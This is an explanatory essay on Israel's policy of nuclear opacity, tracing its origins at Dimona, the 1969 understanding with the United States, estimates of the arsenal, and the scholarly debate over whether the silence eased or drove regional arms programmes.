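# Israeli Nuclear Opacity and the Regional Arms Race

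## What Israel's nuclear opacity is and how it arose

Nuclear opacity (in Hebrew, *amimut*) is Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Most governments and independent analysts believe that Israel built its first weapons in the late 1960s, which would make it the sixth country to do so and the only one in the Middle East. Every other nuclear-armed state has acknowledged its weapons through an official statement or a test. Israeli officials have repeated for some sixty years that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

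Scholars disagree about how this silence affected Israel's neighbours. Some argue that it spared them the pressure to build nuclear weapons. Others argue that the arsenal provoked them anyway, or that the silence made little difference because everyone knew about the arsenal. Much of the disagreement depends on what Israel concealed, from whom, and when the concealment stopped working.

### Dimona and the non-introduction formula

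David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the nuclear programme in the 1950s. The historian Avner Cohen reconstructs his reasons in *Israel*, a chapter on the country's nuclear posture. Israel had no alliance with an outside power, and Ben-Gurion expected further wars and doubted that conventional forces could deter a coalition of Arab armies indefinitely. After the Holocaust, he wanted an insurance policy that depended on nobody else. In the early 1960s, a small group of Israeli intellectuals argued against the bomb on the grounds that if an Arab state built one in response, Israel would be far more exposed than its enemies because it was so small. Cohen treats all of Israel's later policy as an attempt to guard against both dangers by building the weapon while doing as little as possible to provoke Arab states into building their own.

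Israel began secretly building a nuclear reactor near the desert town of Dimona in 1958, with French help. The site included a deep underground plant for extracting weapons-grade plutonium from the reactor's fuel. Cohen considers this plant the clearest sign of what Ben-Gurion intended. Ben-Gurion described the project more loosely to his colleagues, as a way of building "options" for future leaders.

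Israeli officials told the Americans that the site was a textile factory, and Ben-Gurion presented the reactor as part of a scheme to desalinate seawater. Drawing on declassified American papers, Cohen and the archivist William Burr date the discovery to December 1960. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* therefore overstates how long the work stayed hidden when it gives a decade. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) adds that within months of the discovery the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons before the decade was out. The exposure was public, and Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, responded with threats. Israel's neighbours thus knew about the reactor, and had reason to suspect its purpose, years before Israel had a nuclear weapon.

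President Kennedy feared a world of twenty or thirty nuclear states and pressed Israel to accept yearly American visits to Dimona, which continued under President Johnson. The visits found no weapons programme, which Cohen and Burr attribute to Israel's skill at hiding it. After the last inspection, in July 1969, the American team reported that Israeli restrictions had prevented a full examination, and some members blamed Washington for not backing a real inspection.

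The pledge that Israel still uses, now known as the non-introduction formula, came out of the same American questioning. On 2 April 1963, Kennedy asked Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, what he could tell him about Israel's nuclear work. Peres replied that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons into the region, and certainly would not be the first to do so. HotNews.ro's *„Amimut". Culisele programului nuclear israelian, explicate de un profesor din Tel Aviv* recounts the exchange, summarising in Romanian a 2015 article by Ofer Israeli, who teaches strategy at Reichman University and regards the answer as improvised. Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion in 1963, gave the pledge to the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on 18 May 1966.

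According to Cohen and Burr, Israel had reached the nuclear threshold by the end of that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) cites slightly later estimates from two institutes. One dates the first weapons to 1967–1968, and the other gives Israel two bombs by the time the Six-Day War began in June 1967. Eshkol let the scientists finish their development work but forbade the last step, a full-yield test, in which a complete device is exploded at its intended strength. According to Cohen, he did so because a test would have destroyed the credibility of the pledge. Having an untested weapon was consistent with the pledge only if "introduce" meant something narrower than "acquire", and no Israeli official had yet told the Americans that it did.

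### Warnke, Rabin and the meaning of "introduce"

In November 1968, during talks over the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, Paul Warnke, a US assistant secretary of defence, hoped to use the sale to get Israel to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which had opened for signature that summer. The treaty allows the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, now Russia, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts international inspection. Israel had not exploded a device, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons and would have had to give up whatever it had built.

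Warnke asked Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the non-introduction formula meant. Warnke thought a country introduced nuclear weapons by physically having them. Rabin answered that a country introduced them only if it tested and publicly declared them. Under Rabin's definition, Israel could have an untested, undeclared bomb without breaking its promise. Years later, Warnke told one of the two historians that hearing this definition made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

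American officials had been slow to reach that conclusion. In January 1968 the State Department still held that Israel had "not embarked on a program to produce a nuclear weapon". By the spring of 1969 Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary responsible for the Near East, thought Israeli technicians had permission to develop a bomb they could finish at short notice, perhaps with only final assembly and testing left. He expected an Israeli weapon to raise tension with the Arab states and encourage proliferation among them. Burr and Cohen (2014), in *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*, found a near consensus among senior officials that the programme was a threat. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, shared some of the worry. In a July 1969 memorandum quoted in History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, he warned that the Israelis,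 whose survival was in danger, were probably more likely than almost anyone else to use such weapons.

### The understanding of September 1969

Kissinger commissioned a secret review of the options in April 1969. The reviewers did not think they could make Israel abandon its programme. They proposed instead to stop it from assembling complete explosive devices, and wanted Israel to sign the NPT and confirm in private that "introduction" meant possession. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, said he could accept secret research if Israel signed. The reviewers disagreed over whether to threaten to withhold the Phantoms, and in July Nixon decided against it. Packard and Elliot Richardson of the State Department therefore had no leverage when they put their demands to Rabin on 29 July. Rabin gave no answers and later asked them to wait for Prime Minister Golda Meir's visit.

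Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969. No written record of the meeting has come to light. Nixon told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when officials asked to see it, Kissinger noted that Nixon had never done so. The State Department had advised Nixon before the meeting that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb". Cohen and Burr think it likely that Meir admitted this, openly or by implication, after which there was little point in asking for a promise of non-possession. They describe this account as informed speculation.

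There is better evidence for the terms than for the conversation itself, because both governments acted on them. *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers behind the article, documents what they did. On 7 October Rabin delivered his late replies, which said that Israel would not become a nuclear power, would decide on the NPT after its coming election, and would not deploy strategic missiles until 1972. Kissinger, who had been content with a private assurance that Israel was a "non-nuclear weapons State", advised Nixon in November that the new wording would give the administration something to cite for the record and a "rationale for standing down". In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that, in light of Nixon's conversation with Meir, Israel had no intention of signing the NPT. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona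 without telling the officials who were still trying to schedule the next one.

Cohen and Burr infer from these papers that Israel agreed not to test, declare or otherwise reveal its weapon, and that in return the United States agreed to stop pressing Israel over the programme and the NPT. Neither side published the terms, and no single document sets them out.

Officials in Washington kept their side of the arrangement. In 1975 a congressman asked what the State Department knew about the Israeli programme. American intelligence was already convinced that Israel had the bomb, and the CIA was willing to say so, but State Department officials wanted a much vaguer reply. They argued in an internal memorandum that an official American statement "would have the effect of fact" and would have serious political consequences in the Middle East if it leaked. They had no evidence for this, but their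 argument is an early sign that people who already knew the facts still expected an official admission to make a difference.

This history makes opacity look more like a series of expedients than a strategy. Peres improvised an answer to an American president, Eshkol ruled out a test to protect that answer, and Meir and Nixon made the result permanent because it let each of them avoid a confrontation. At every step the most important audience was in Washington. If so, any calming effect on the Arab states was largely a by-product. This account can be taken too far, however, because fear of an Arab bomb had been part of the Israeli argument since the early 1960s, independently of the Americans. Henry Owen of the State Department also wrote in February 1969 that the Israelis would probably work in secret because they recognised how much harm disclosure would do. Cohen, too, denies that tactics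 explain why the policy lasted so long. He argues that Israelis came to treat the subject as a taboo and continued to do so long after the secret was out.

### How the policy works

Israel has never carried out an acknowledged nuclear test or made an explicit nuclear threat. Its military censors do not let journalists refer to the weapons as a fact, so Israeli newspapers attribute everything they print on the subject to "foreign sources". The practice continues. When American researchers published a new estimate of the arsenal in November 2026, ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* attributed the details to the foreign article and said that the censor had approved them.

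Ofer Israeli identifies two elements in the policy. Israel avoids tests and announcements, but it also strengthens its image as a nuclear power through leaks, hints and indirect evidence, since a weapon that other governments have never heard of cannot deter them. In a recent example, one of Israel's six German-built Dolphin-class submarines, which may be able to carry nuclear weapons, surfaced off the coast during the 2026 war with Iran. The army called its activity routine and cleared a photograph of it for publication, according to The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026). Outsiders can only guess which events of this kind are deliberate. IsraelInfo's *Израиль хвастается десятками ядерных боеголовок*, a commentary on the November 2026 coverage, argued that so many censor-approved stories appearing at once proved somebody wanted them published, but the censor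 may simply have seen no reason to stop them.

Because of opacity, Israeli diplomats must defend their country's absence from the NPT without mentioning the obvious reason, which is that it has nuclear weapons. They argue that a hostile state could abuse the treaty's inspection system to develop weapons, and that the treaty does not suit a region whose states do not all recognise one another. Since the 1970s they have instead supported the idea of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons once peace is achieved. Cohen takes this commitment more seriously than most critics would. In his view, it means that Israel, unlike India or Pakistan, has never claimed a right to keep the bomb.

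In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress that most of the world believes Israel has nuclear weapons, but that the United States does not discuss the matter officially because Israel has never publicly said it has them, as Arutz Sheva's *מחקר* reports. He was responding to thirty Democratic members of Congress, who had written to him the month before to demand an end to this silence on the ground that the United States was fighting a war against Iran alongside Israel.

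Opacity therefore differs from full secrecy, in which outsiders do not know that a programme exists. Dimona was secret in this sense for about two years. Opacity also differs from real doubt, such as American officials had in 1968 and 1969, when they knew of the programme but could not tell whether a finished weapon existed. Many writers translate *amimut* as "ambiguity", which blurs the distinction between opacity and doubt. All the interested parties now know that the arsenal exists, though Israel does not officially admit it. Outsiders are still uncertain how many weapons Israel has, of what kind, and when it would use them. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, reduced that uncertainty in 1986, but Israel's official position did not change.

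### The size of the arsenal

Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimate that Israel has about 90 nuclear warheads, the same figure as in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' previous assessment five years earlier. Their estimate appeared in the Bulletin on 10 November 2026, and the Israeli press quoted it that month. Because there are no official numbers, the researchers calculate how much weapons-grade plutonium Israel has produced and compare it with the aircraft and missiles that could carry a warhead. The Bulletin's *Nuclear Notebook* (2022) also describes this method.

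Israel's plutonium alone would suggest a much larger force. Israel may have accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms by the start of 2025, and a warhead of the type the researchers consider likely needs 4 to 5 kilograms, so the whole stock would be enough for 160 to 250 warheads. That range is a total, although Horovitz's *Israel has some 90 nuclear bombs* presents it as an addition to the existing 90. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle do not believe that Israel has turned all of its plutonium into weapons. They argue that some of it is probably a strategic reserve and that Israel has a limited number of delivery systems: up to 50 Jericho ballistic missiles, perhaps one or two squadrons of F-16 aircraft, and possibly the submarines. The newest Jericho has a range of more than 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of Iran.

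Older estimates ranged from fewer than 100 warheads to 200 or more, and Kristensen and Knight-Boyle admit that their own estimate is uncertain. A government in Cairo, Baghdad or Tehran that planned for the worst could therefore reasonably have assumed an arsenal twice as large as the one these researchers consider likely.

### Two comparisons

Judging whether opacity calmed or provoked Israel's neighbours requires comparing it with an alternative, either an Israel that has tested or announced the same weapons or an Israel with no nuclear weapons. People debating the question often switch between these two comparisons.

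Opacity and the arsenal itself can have different effects on how hard a neighbouring government works towards a bomb. The effect of the arsenal is the difference between that government's effort when Israel has an undeclared bomb and its effort when Israel has none. The effect of opacity is how much that effort would change if Israel declared its bomb. Some say that silence eased the pressure on neighbours to arm, which implies that they would have worked much harder in response to a declared bomb. Others say that the arsenal drove the neighbours to arm, and that they would have done much less if Israel had no bomb. Both groups could be right, since a hidden bomb may provoke a government that an announced one would have provoked more. If silence changed little, neighbours would have worked about as hard whether or not Israel declared its bomb.

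The distinction limits what historical evidence can prove. If a neighbour began a weapons programme because of Dimona, that is evidence that the arsenal provoked it, but not that an Israeli announcement would have made it hurry. If a neighbour held back, Israel's silence may have helped, but the neighbour might have held back after an announcement too. Measuring the effect of opacity would require comparing an undeclared bomb with a declared one, and Israel has never declared its arsenal.

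A declaration would have affected Israel's relations with the United States as well as what its neighbours heard. In 1969 American tolerance depended on Israel's silence. If Meir had announced the bomb, she would have broken her understanding with Nixon within months of making it. Washington might then have gone back to demanding that Israel sign the NPT, or offered the Arab states something in compensation. An estimate of D has to include the American response.

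## The view that silence reduced pressure on neighbours to arm

People who think opacity calmed the region argue that if Israel had acknowledged its nuclear weapons, through an official statement or a test, Arab leaders would have been more likely to build their own, even though they would have learned little new.

The main academic defender of this view is Yair Evron, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University. His book on the subject appeared in 1994, when some Israeli strategists wanted their country to base its security on nuclear weapons. *Israel's Nuclear Dilemma* (1995), a review of the book in Middle East Quarterly, names Shai Feldman and Shlomo Aronson as the people he was mainly answering. Evron thought that an open nuclear strategy would probably set off widespread proliferation in an unstable region. In his view, the undeclared bomb had preserved American aid, deterred threats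 to Israel's existence and impeded Arab attempts to acquire nuclear weapons. Evron (1994) also pointed out that, apart from Iraq, the Arab states had so far refrained from developing them.

In a later article, *Israel's Posture of Nuclear Ambiguity*, Evron (2012) calls the policy a "diplomatic fiction" and argues that such fictions matter. He does not think Israel planned it to calm its neighbours. In his account, governments are under pressure to respond because they suffer politically and militarily when others see that they have not matched a rival's weapon. Evron thinks this pressure depends on what Israel says as well as on what it has.

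### Arab leaders and their publics

If Israel had announced its bomb in 1970, newspapers, army officers and rival Arab leaders would have asked Egypt's president how he would respond. He could have started a weapons programme, at great expense and at the risk of an Israeli attack, or admitted that Egypt could not match its enemy. Because Israel announced nothing, he could put off the choice.

*The Value of Nuclear Ambiguity in the Face of a Nuclear Iran* (Raz, 2011) includes this view among the arguments made by Israeli supporters of opacity. They believe that opacity helped leaders in the region withstand public and political pressure for a bomb. They also believe that it strengthened people in Arab countries who argued against nuclear weapons, and that an Israeli declaration would have strengthened those who wanted them.

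Opacity did not spare Egyptians all humiliation, however. *Nuclear Politics in the Middle East* (Eisenstadt, 1995) summarises a Washington seminar at which Feldman said that Egyptians found Israel's nuclear work humiliating because Arab states could not match it, and because Western countries seemed to tolerate it while obstructing any similar Arab effort. They felt this without any Israeli announcement, and the Western tolerance they resented was partly a result of opacity. The argument can therefore only be that silence spared Arab leaders a public challenge they would have had to answer when it came.

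Egypt responded to the arsenal through diplomacy. In 1995 it refused to support the indefinite extension of the NPT unless Israel signed. Evron regards such campaigns as Egypt's substitute for a weapons programme, and thinks opacity made the substitution easier. As long as Israel admitted nothing, Egypt and the other Arab states could tolerate the arsenal in practice while still demanding that Israel join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. If Israel had declared its weapons, Egyptian ministers would have had to explain why Egypt should stay in a treaty that did not bind Israel.

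Evron offers some evidence that Arab governments shared this view. Citing the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, he reports that the Arab League decided at its March 2009 summit that Arab states would leave the NPT if Israel declared its weapons. He adds that Egyptian delegates said privately at international conferences that an open Israeli posture would considerably increase domestic pressure on Egypt to build a bomb.

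Neither piece of evidence is strong. Leaving the treaty would still have been far from building a weapon, and the Arab governments may never have intended to carry out the threat. Nobody can check the private conversations. Still, it would be odd to threaten Israel over an announcement that made no difference. The threat suggests that Arab governments expected a declaration to cause them trouble, or at least that they wanted to keep open the possibility of Israel joining the NPT.

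The official Arab reaction to Mordechai Vanunu's disclosures in 1986, which Cohen describes as relatively muted, also fits the argument. Arab governments had learned more about the programme, but Israel had still admitted nothing. But the example is weakened because Western governments were just as quiet, and their publics were not demanding a bomb to match Israel's. Cohen says the revelations became a political issue in only one Western country, Norway, because it had sold Israel heavy water for the reactor in the late 1950s.

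### A weapon of last resort

A government's fear of a rival's bomb depends partly on what it thinks the bomb is for. Defenders of opacity argue that Israel's weapons looked like a safeguard against its own destruction, and that a neighbour with no plans to destroy Israel had little reason to fear them.

There is a good deal in Israeli conduct to support this reading. According to Cohen, Ben-Gurion kept the army organised for conventional war and left the nuclear project in the hands of civilian scientists. In the middle and late 1960s, Israeli defence thinkers identified four situations that might justify using the weapon:

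- an Arab army breaking through into populated areas within Israel's post-1949 borders
- the destruction of the Israeli air force
- devastating air attacks on Israeli cities, or chemical or biological attacks on them
- a nuclear attack on Israeli territory.

All four seemed extremely unlikely even then. Cohen also believes Israel decided against producing and deploying tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, though he calls his account of the arsenal's design an educated guess.

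Opacity reinforced this restraint because a government that does not admit to having a weapon cannot easily threaten anyone with it. According to Cohen, the 1969 understanding with Nixon also committed Israel not to make such threats. Arab leaders did not have to listen to Israeli generals describing targets in Egypt or Syria, as they might have if the arsenal had been an ordinary part of military planning.

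Some Israelis make a larger claim, that the weapon helped persuade Arab states that Israel was there to stay and so prepared the way for peace. *Security Implications of the Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction in the Middle East* quotes Shimon Peres as saying in 1998 that Israel had built its nuclear option "not in order to have a Hiroshima but an Oslo", referring to the Israeli-Palestinian accords of 1993. Cohen finds hints of the same idea in remarks by Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, during his visit to Jerusalem in 1977. A state that has accepted Israel's existence has less reason to want a bomb. But if Arab leaders changed their minds because Israel could not be destroyed, they were responding to the arsenal, and they might have drawn the same conclusion from a declared one. Cohen himself says that the political effects of opacity are hard to measure.

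The greater weakness in the argument is that Israel kept most of these limits secret. Its silence avoided threats, but it also prevented Israel from reassuring its neighbours. Egyptians could not inspect the arsenal or read the rules for using it. Feldman reported that they took the arsenal's apparent size as a sign that Israel was willing to use nuclear weapons on the battlefield. They also feared that Israel would use its advantage to impose its will on the Arab states, and that a less rational Israeli government might one day control the weapons. These are examples of worst-case inference, in which a rival without good information assumes that a hidden capability is as large or threatening as it could be.

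Silence did little to limit the weapons themselves. Cohen concludes that the programme probably had more freedom of action than a visible one would have, because outsiders could not interfere with what they did not know about. Neighbours who tried to estimate what Dimona was producing had reason to worry, though the absence of Israeli threats might have calmed those who noticed nothing else.

### American protection and the missing precedent

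American officials had their own reasons for wanting the weapon to stay hidden. In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, dated 19 July 1969, Kissinger (1969) observed that the United States could not control Israel's programme and might not want to try. He thought Washington might still persuade the Israelis to keep what they had secret, which would be enough for American purposes because the programme's international implications "are not triggered until it becomes public knowledge". Burr and Cohen found an even blunter line in the same draft, where he called public knowledge "almost as dangerous as possession itself".

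According to The Washington Times (2009), Kissinger also worried that an Israeli announcement or test could lead the Soviet Union to offer Arab states a nuclear guarantee. His concern shows that a senior official who was fairly sure of the facts expected publicity itself to have large effects. It is not evidence that he expected Arab governments to build a bomb, because a Soviet guarantee might have made one less necessary.

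After 1969, the United States defended Israel when other countries criticised its nuclear programme at the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections under the NPT. Cohen thinks opacity would have been less successful without this support, which also influenced how other Western governments treated Israel. Opacity allowed Washington to protect Israel while urging the rest of the world to give up nuclear weapons. If Israel had declared its arsenal, American diplomats would have had to punish an ally or explain to Egypt why it had to forgo nuclear weapons when Israel did not.

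Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, argue that the United States tried to stop South Africa and Pakistan, as well as Israel, from acquiring the bomb and, when it failed, tried to prevent further steps such as testing. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, IDSA's review of Rabinowitz's book on these arrangements, explains that American officials saw a test as openly damaging to their non-proliferation goals and a possible embarrassment to themselves. Their tolerance of a nuclear programme depended heavily on how visible it was to others.

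Kissinger warned in his memorandum that the United States would become complicit in Israel's possession of nuclear weapons, and would find this hard to defend given its stated wish to limit their spread. He also pointed out that Israel could reveal the weapons "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any pledge. Both warnings proved accurate. The charge of a double standard became one of Egypt's main complaints, and Evron notes that Iran makes it continually. He thinks Iran's version would be more convincing if Israel declared its weapons. That is plausible, but American protection still gave Israel's neighbours a grievance while helping to restrain them.

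The last argument is that silence avoids setting a precedent. A country that openly keeps nuclear weapons outside the NPT without losing American support shows others that they might do the same. Israel has never claimed a right to the bomb, so other governments have no Israeli justification to cite as their own. Raz reports the argument that opacity lets Israel present itself as an opponent of a regional arms race, and that a declaration would amount to approving one. Cohen expected that once Israel dropped the policy, it would stop being a "benign proliferator", and that Israel and Iran would come to resemble India and Pakistan.

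Evron uses India and Pakistan as his main comparison. Before 1998, most observers knew or suspected that both countries had small nuclear arsenals. When both tested that year, other governments still concluded that they had crossed an important threshold, and the tests significantly damaged the NPT. Evron infers that undeclared weapons are less provocative than declared ones. The case does show that acknowledgement can matter even when an arsenal is already widely known or suspected. It is less clear that a declaration alone would have had this effect, because a test also proves that a country can make a device explode. Evron's evidence is also about how outsiders regarded the two countries, and he names no third country that began building a bomb as a result.

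### What the view concedes and predicts

Israel has remained the only nuclear-armed state in the region for far longer than early critics expected. In the early 1960s, Israeli opponents of the bomb predicted that this monopoly would be brief and that the Soviet Union would not allow it to last. Cohen wrote in 2008 that the consequences had been more benign than people had feared.

His overall verdict is much more cautious. He calls the record "mixed, ambiguous, and ultimately incomplete", and counts hostile nuclear programmes in Egypt in the 1960s, Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s, Libya in the 1990s and, at the time he was writing, Iran. The first three failed through luck and policy. He says opacity was "probably" a moderating force, but certainly not strong enough to prevent such programmes from arising. He considered Iran the most difficult case, and it has since led to open fighting. JURIST's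 *Iran, Israel, and the Risks of Nuclear War* (2026) records a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 and American and Israeli attacks on Iran in February 2026.

Raz is more confident, arguing that almost half a century without a declared nuclear power in the Middle East proves the logic of the policy. Yet he also describes Israel as a gatekeeper that stays outside the nuclear club and lets nobody else in, and he treats its preventive bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 as direct results of that role. If a monopoly survives because its owner bombs reactors, its survival is poor evidence that the neighbours felt little pressure to arm. Raz adds that opacity gives such attacks more international legitimacy. If he is right, the policy helped to keep the region free of other bombs partly by making force easier to use, which is a different mechanism from reducing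 other governments' interest in having them.

Evron considers Egypt the only state that really matters in judging whether opacity reduced Arab motives to arm. But the Stimson Center's summary of a study by Evron, in *Weapons of Mass Destruction in the Middle East*, attributes Egypt's past restraint to limited resources and a decision to concentrate on conventional forces. Both reasons could have applied even if Israel had declared its bomb. Evron also contends in *Israel's Nuclear Dilemma* that the arsenal had not influenced Arab military policy towards Israel, except in Iraq's case. Opacity may have reduced the arsenal's influence, but if Arab governments were simply not very concerned about the bomb, there was little pressure for opacity to relieve.

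The most defensible version of his argument is that Egypt decided against a bomb for other reasons, and that opacity made it easier to stick to that decision. How much opacity helped depends on how firm those reasons were. Michael Eisenstadt, speaking at the same 1995 seminar as Feldman, thought that the choice to build nuclear weapons was mainly political and that money was not a major constraint. If that was true of Egypt, its leaders had more choice than Evron's reference to limited resources implies, and domestic pressure could have mattered more.

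If opacity reduced the pressure to respond, governments that knew about the Israeli bomb and could have tried to match it should often have held back. Leaks and intelligence reports should cause private alarm and some protest, while a declaration or test should cause stronger reactions, such as larger budgets, threats to leave treaties or new weapons programmes.

The prediction about acknowledgement is the more useful of the two because a stronger reaction to acknowledgement would be inconsistent with the claim that silence changed little. Restraint is consistent with both views. Israel has never declared its bomb, so the evidence has to come from partial disclosures and from other countries that ended their silence.

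### Israeli analysts and Arab motives

One objection to this argument is that most of the people who make it are Israelis explaining what Arab leaders were thinking. Cohen writes that "most Israeli analysts" believe the undeclared deterrent contributed to regional stability, and he cites Israeli writers in support, including himself and Evron. Their evidence is largely what Arab states did or did not do, together with remarks by Egyptians. Neither shows directly how Arab governments made their decisions.

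Israelis also have reasons to want the argument to be true. Cohen says they have "fallen in love with the posture", and that opacity lets the security bureaucracy work without much public scrutiny. According to Raz, the military journalist Ze'ev Schiff thought opacity should be eligible for the Israel Security Prize. A policy this popular at home is likely to get credit for good outcomes that had other causes.

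Israelis have never been unanimous about opacity, which weakens the objection. Raz lists the arguments of those who want an open deterrent. They argue, among other things, that the region already treats Israel as a nuclear state and that opacity did not prevent the Iraqi, Libyan, Syrian and Iranian projects. Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly told Prime Minister Ariel Sharon in 2001 that Israel should end the secrecy if Iran came close to a nuclear capability. Cohen himself was arguing for a change of policy by 2010.

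James Harden, a US Air Force major, reached a similar conclusion in his Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Israeli Nuclear Weapons and War in the Middle East* (1997). He found that opacity reduced the pressure for preventive attacks but increased the chance of miscalculation. One of his main cases was Egypt's plan to strike Dimona in 1967, which Nasser did not carry out. Harden recommended that if the United States could not dissuade a country from acquiring nuclear weapons, it should encourage that country to keep them undeclared. He was writing about war, however, and a neighbour that decides against bombing a reactor may still build its own. He also admits that some of the historical evidence is vague.

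Kissinger's evidence is harder to weigh. He was not Israeli and would have preferred Israel to have no bomb, but in the summer of 1969 he was preparing advice for a president who did not want a confrontation with Israel. David Packard, who had access to much the same intelligence, warned that failing to press the Israelis would involve the United States in "a conspiracy with Israel" and leave matters dangerous to American security in Israeli hands.

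The best answer to the objection is that Arab officials, as well as Evron and Cohen, have said that acknowledgement would make matters worse. The evidence includes the Arab League's reported decision, the Egyptian delegates' private remarks, and a warning against an Israeli declaration from Nabil Fahmy, a former Egyptian foreign minister. But these officials were also trying to influence Israel, and they had good reason to exaggerate what their governments would do.

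## The view that the undeclared arsenal drove neighbours to arm

The Arab officials who warned Israel against acknowledging its weapons still considered the undeclared arsenal harmful. Egyptian diplomats have argued for decades that it encourages other governments to arm. The Israeli political scientist Zeev Maoz came to a similar conclusion and went further than most critics, arguing that the weapons had brought Israel almost no benefit.

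### Maoz's argument

In *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy* (International Security, 2003), Maoz challenged the common belief that opacity had deterred an all-out Arab attack for more than thirty years. He credited Israel's conventional forces instead, along with its leaders' growing willingness to negotiate after the 1973 war. He argued that the nuclear policy had accelerated the region's conventional arms race and set off another in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while its secrecy had prevented Israelis from openly debating whether it worked. He proposed that Israel give up its nuclear weapons and join its neighbours in a zone free of them.

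Maoz needed to refute the claim that the bomb had saved Israel from destruction before he assessed the harm it had done. Most Israelis would have accepted a few more Arab chemical weapons in exchange for their country's survival, but without that benefit they had nothing to weigh against the damage.

Maoz, in *Defending the Holy Land*, a critique of Israeli security policy, contends that there was little for the bomb to deter. Arab leaders often spoke of destroying Israel, but they never committed the troops or money this would have required, and they betrayed one another too often to fight as a real coalition. He also claims that whenever Israel armed its nuclear weapons in a crisis, it failed to get the result it wanted. He attributes the limited aims of Arab armies to their governments' limited goals and to Israel's conventional strength. He argues that Arab leaders made peace when Israel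 seemed moderate, and that its military power mattered much less.

Accounts differ on whether Israel's nuclear capability influenced Egypt's decision to make peace. Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister during the negotiations, often said that Anwar Sadat, on his first night in Jerusalem, had cited that capability as a main reason for making peace. Cohen reports that Mustafa Khalil, Sadat's prime minister, confirmed this to him in 1990. W. Andrew Terrill, in a chapter on Egyptian nuclear diplomacy in the same Air University volume as Cohen's, finds no evidence that fear of a nuclear attack significantly influenced Sadat.

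In the arms race Maoz describes, some governments tried to develop nuclear weapons, while others settled for chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles, which he calls the "poor man's WMD". He attributes most Arab programmes of these kinds largely to Israel's nuclear policy. He argues that secrecy made matters worse because defence industry officials could develop weapons that went well beyond a last resort, and neighbours could easily conclude that Israel meant to use them in an ordinary war.

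Maoz's claim about conventional weapons is the weakest part of his argument. He argues that most Arab states spent a fairly small share of their national income on their armed forces, which is hard to reconcile with a race driven by fear of a nuclear neighbour. A 1992 analysis published by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, dates the conventional race to the mid-1950s, before work began at Dimona, and attributes its sharp escalation in the 1970s to the 1973 war, oil revenues and foreign aid.

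He has a better case on chemical weapons. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity*, an article written during Mohamed Morsi's presidency of Egypt, describes them as a cheaper, second-tier deterrent that could do unacceptable damage to a small, mostly urban country. But it attributes their acquisition to Israel's nuclear and conventional superiority together, so the effect of the bomb alone is unclear. The dates also weaken his case. According to Cohen, Ben-Gurion knew by 1955 that Egypt had some chemical weapons capability, and apparently ordered Israel to strengthen its own programme in response. Dimona therefore cannot explain why Egypt acquired these weapons, though it may help explain why Egypt kept and improved them.

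Maoz and Evron draw nearly opposite conclusions about nuclear programmes from the same history, since Evron thought the arsenal had influenced only one country's military policy, Iraq's. Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, writing for the Stimson Center in 2023, is closer to Maoz. He considers the wish to balance Israel's arsenal a main motive for Egypt's nuclear efforts in the 1960s, Libya's from the 1980s and Syria's in this century. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity* also blames the arsenal but leaves Libya out, arguing that deterring Israel was not a high priority for Muammar Gaddafi.

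### Beres's reply

Louis René Beres, a professor of international law at Purdue University, replied in The Jewish Press that Maoz had ignored the history of the conflict. Arab governments and Iran had called for Israel's destruction and repeatedly broken their legal commitments. Iran had pursued nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT. Beres thought a disarmed Israel would be at the mercy of these governments. Even if they respected a nuclear-free zone, their combined conventional, chemical and biological forces could in time overwhelm such a small country. He also argued that nobody could reliably verify that several hostile states had all disarmed.

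He also believed that Israel's bomb made a regional nuclear war less likely, because an enemy would hesitate to retaliate if Israel used conventional forces to destroy weapons that threatened its existence. Without the bomb, he argued, the same attack would probably start a much wider war. Beres and Maoz continued the argument in *Correspondence* (2004), an exchange of letters in International Security.

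Beres is strongest on verification. Iraq hid a large nuclear programme while it belonged to the NPT. As Cohen points out, the treaty's inspectors mainly checked whether states had diverted declared material, and they were poorly equipped to find secret sites. Beres's view of Arab intentions has held up less well. He had little doubt that Egypt would join an Arab attack on Israel if it saw an opportunity, but it has not done so.

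He also defends the weapons but says little about Israel's silence over them. He believes Arab hostility was the root of the problem, which implies that the neighbours would have armed themselves even if Israel had never built a bomb. Maoz argues that they armed because Israel built one. Both explanations could hold even if the silence made no difference.

### Egypt and the weapons-free zone

Egyptian diplomats argue that a treaty binding every state in the region except Israel is an unacceptable double standard, and that this inequality is itself a cause of proliferation.

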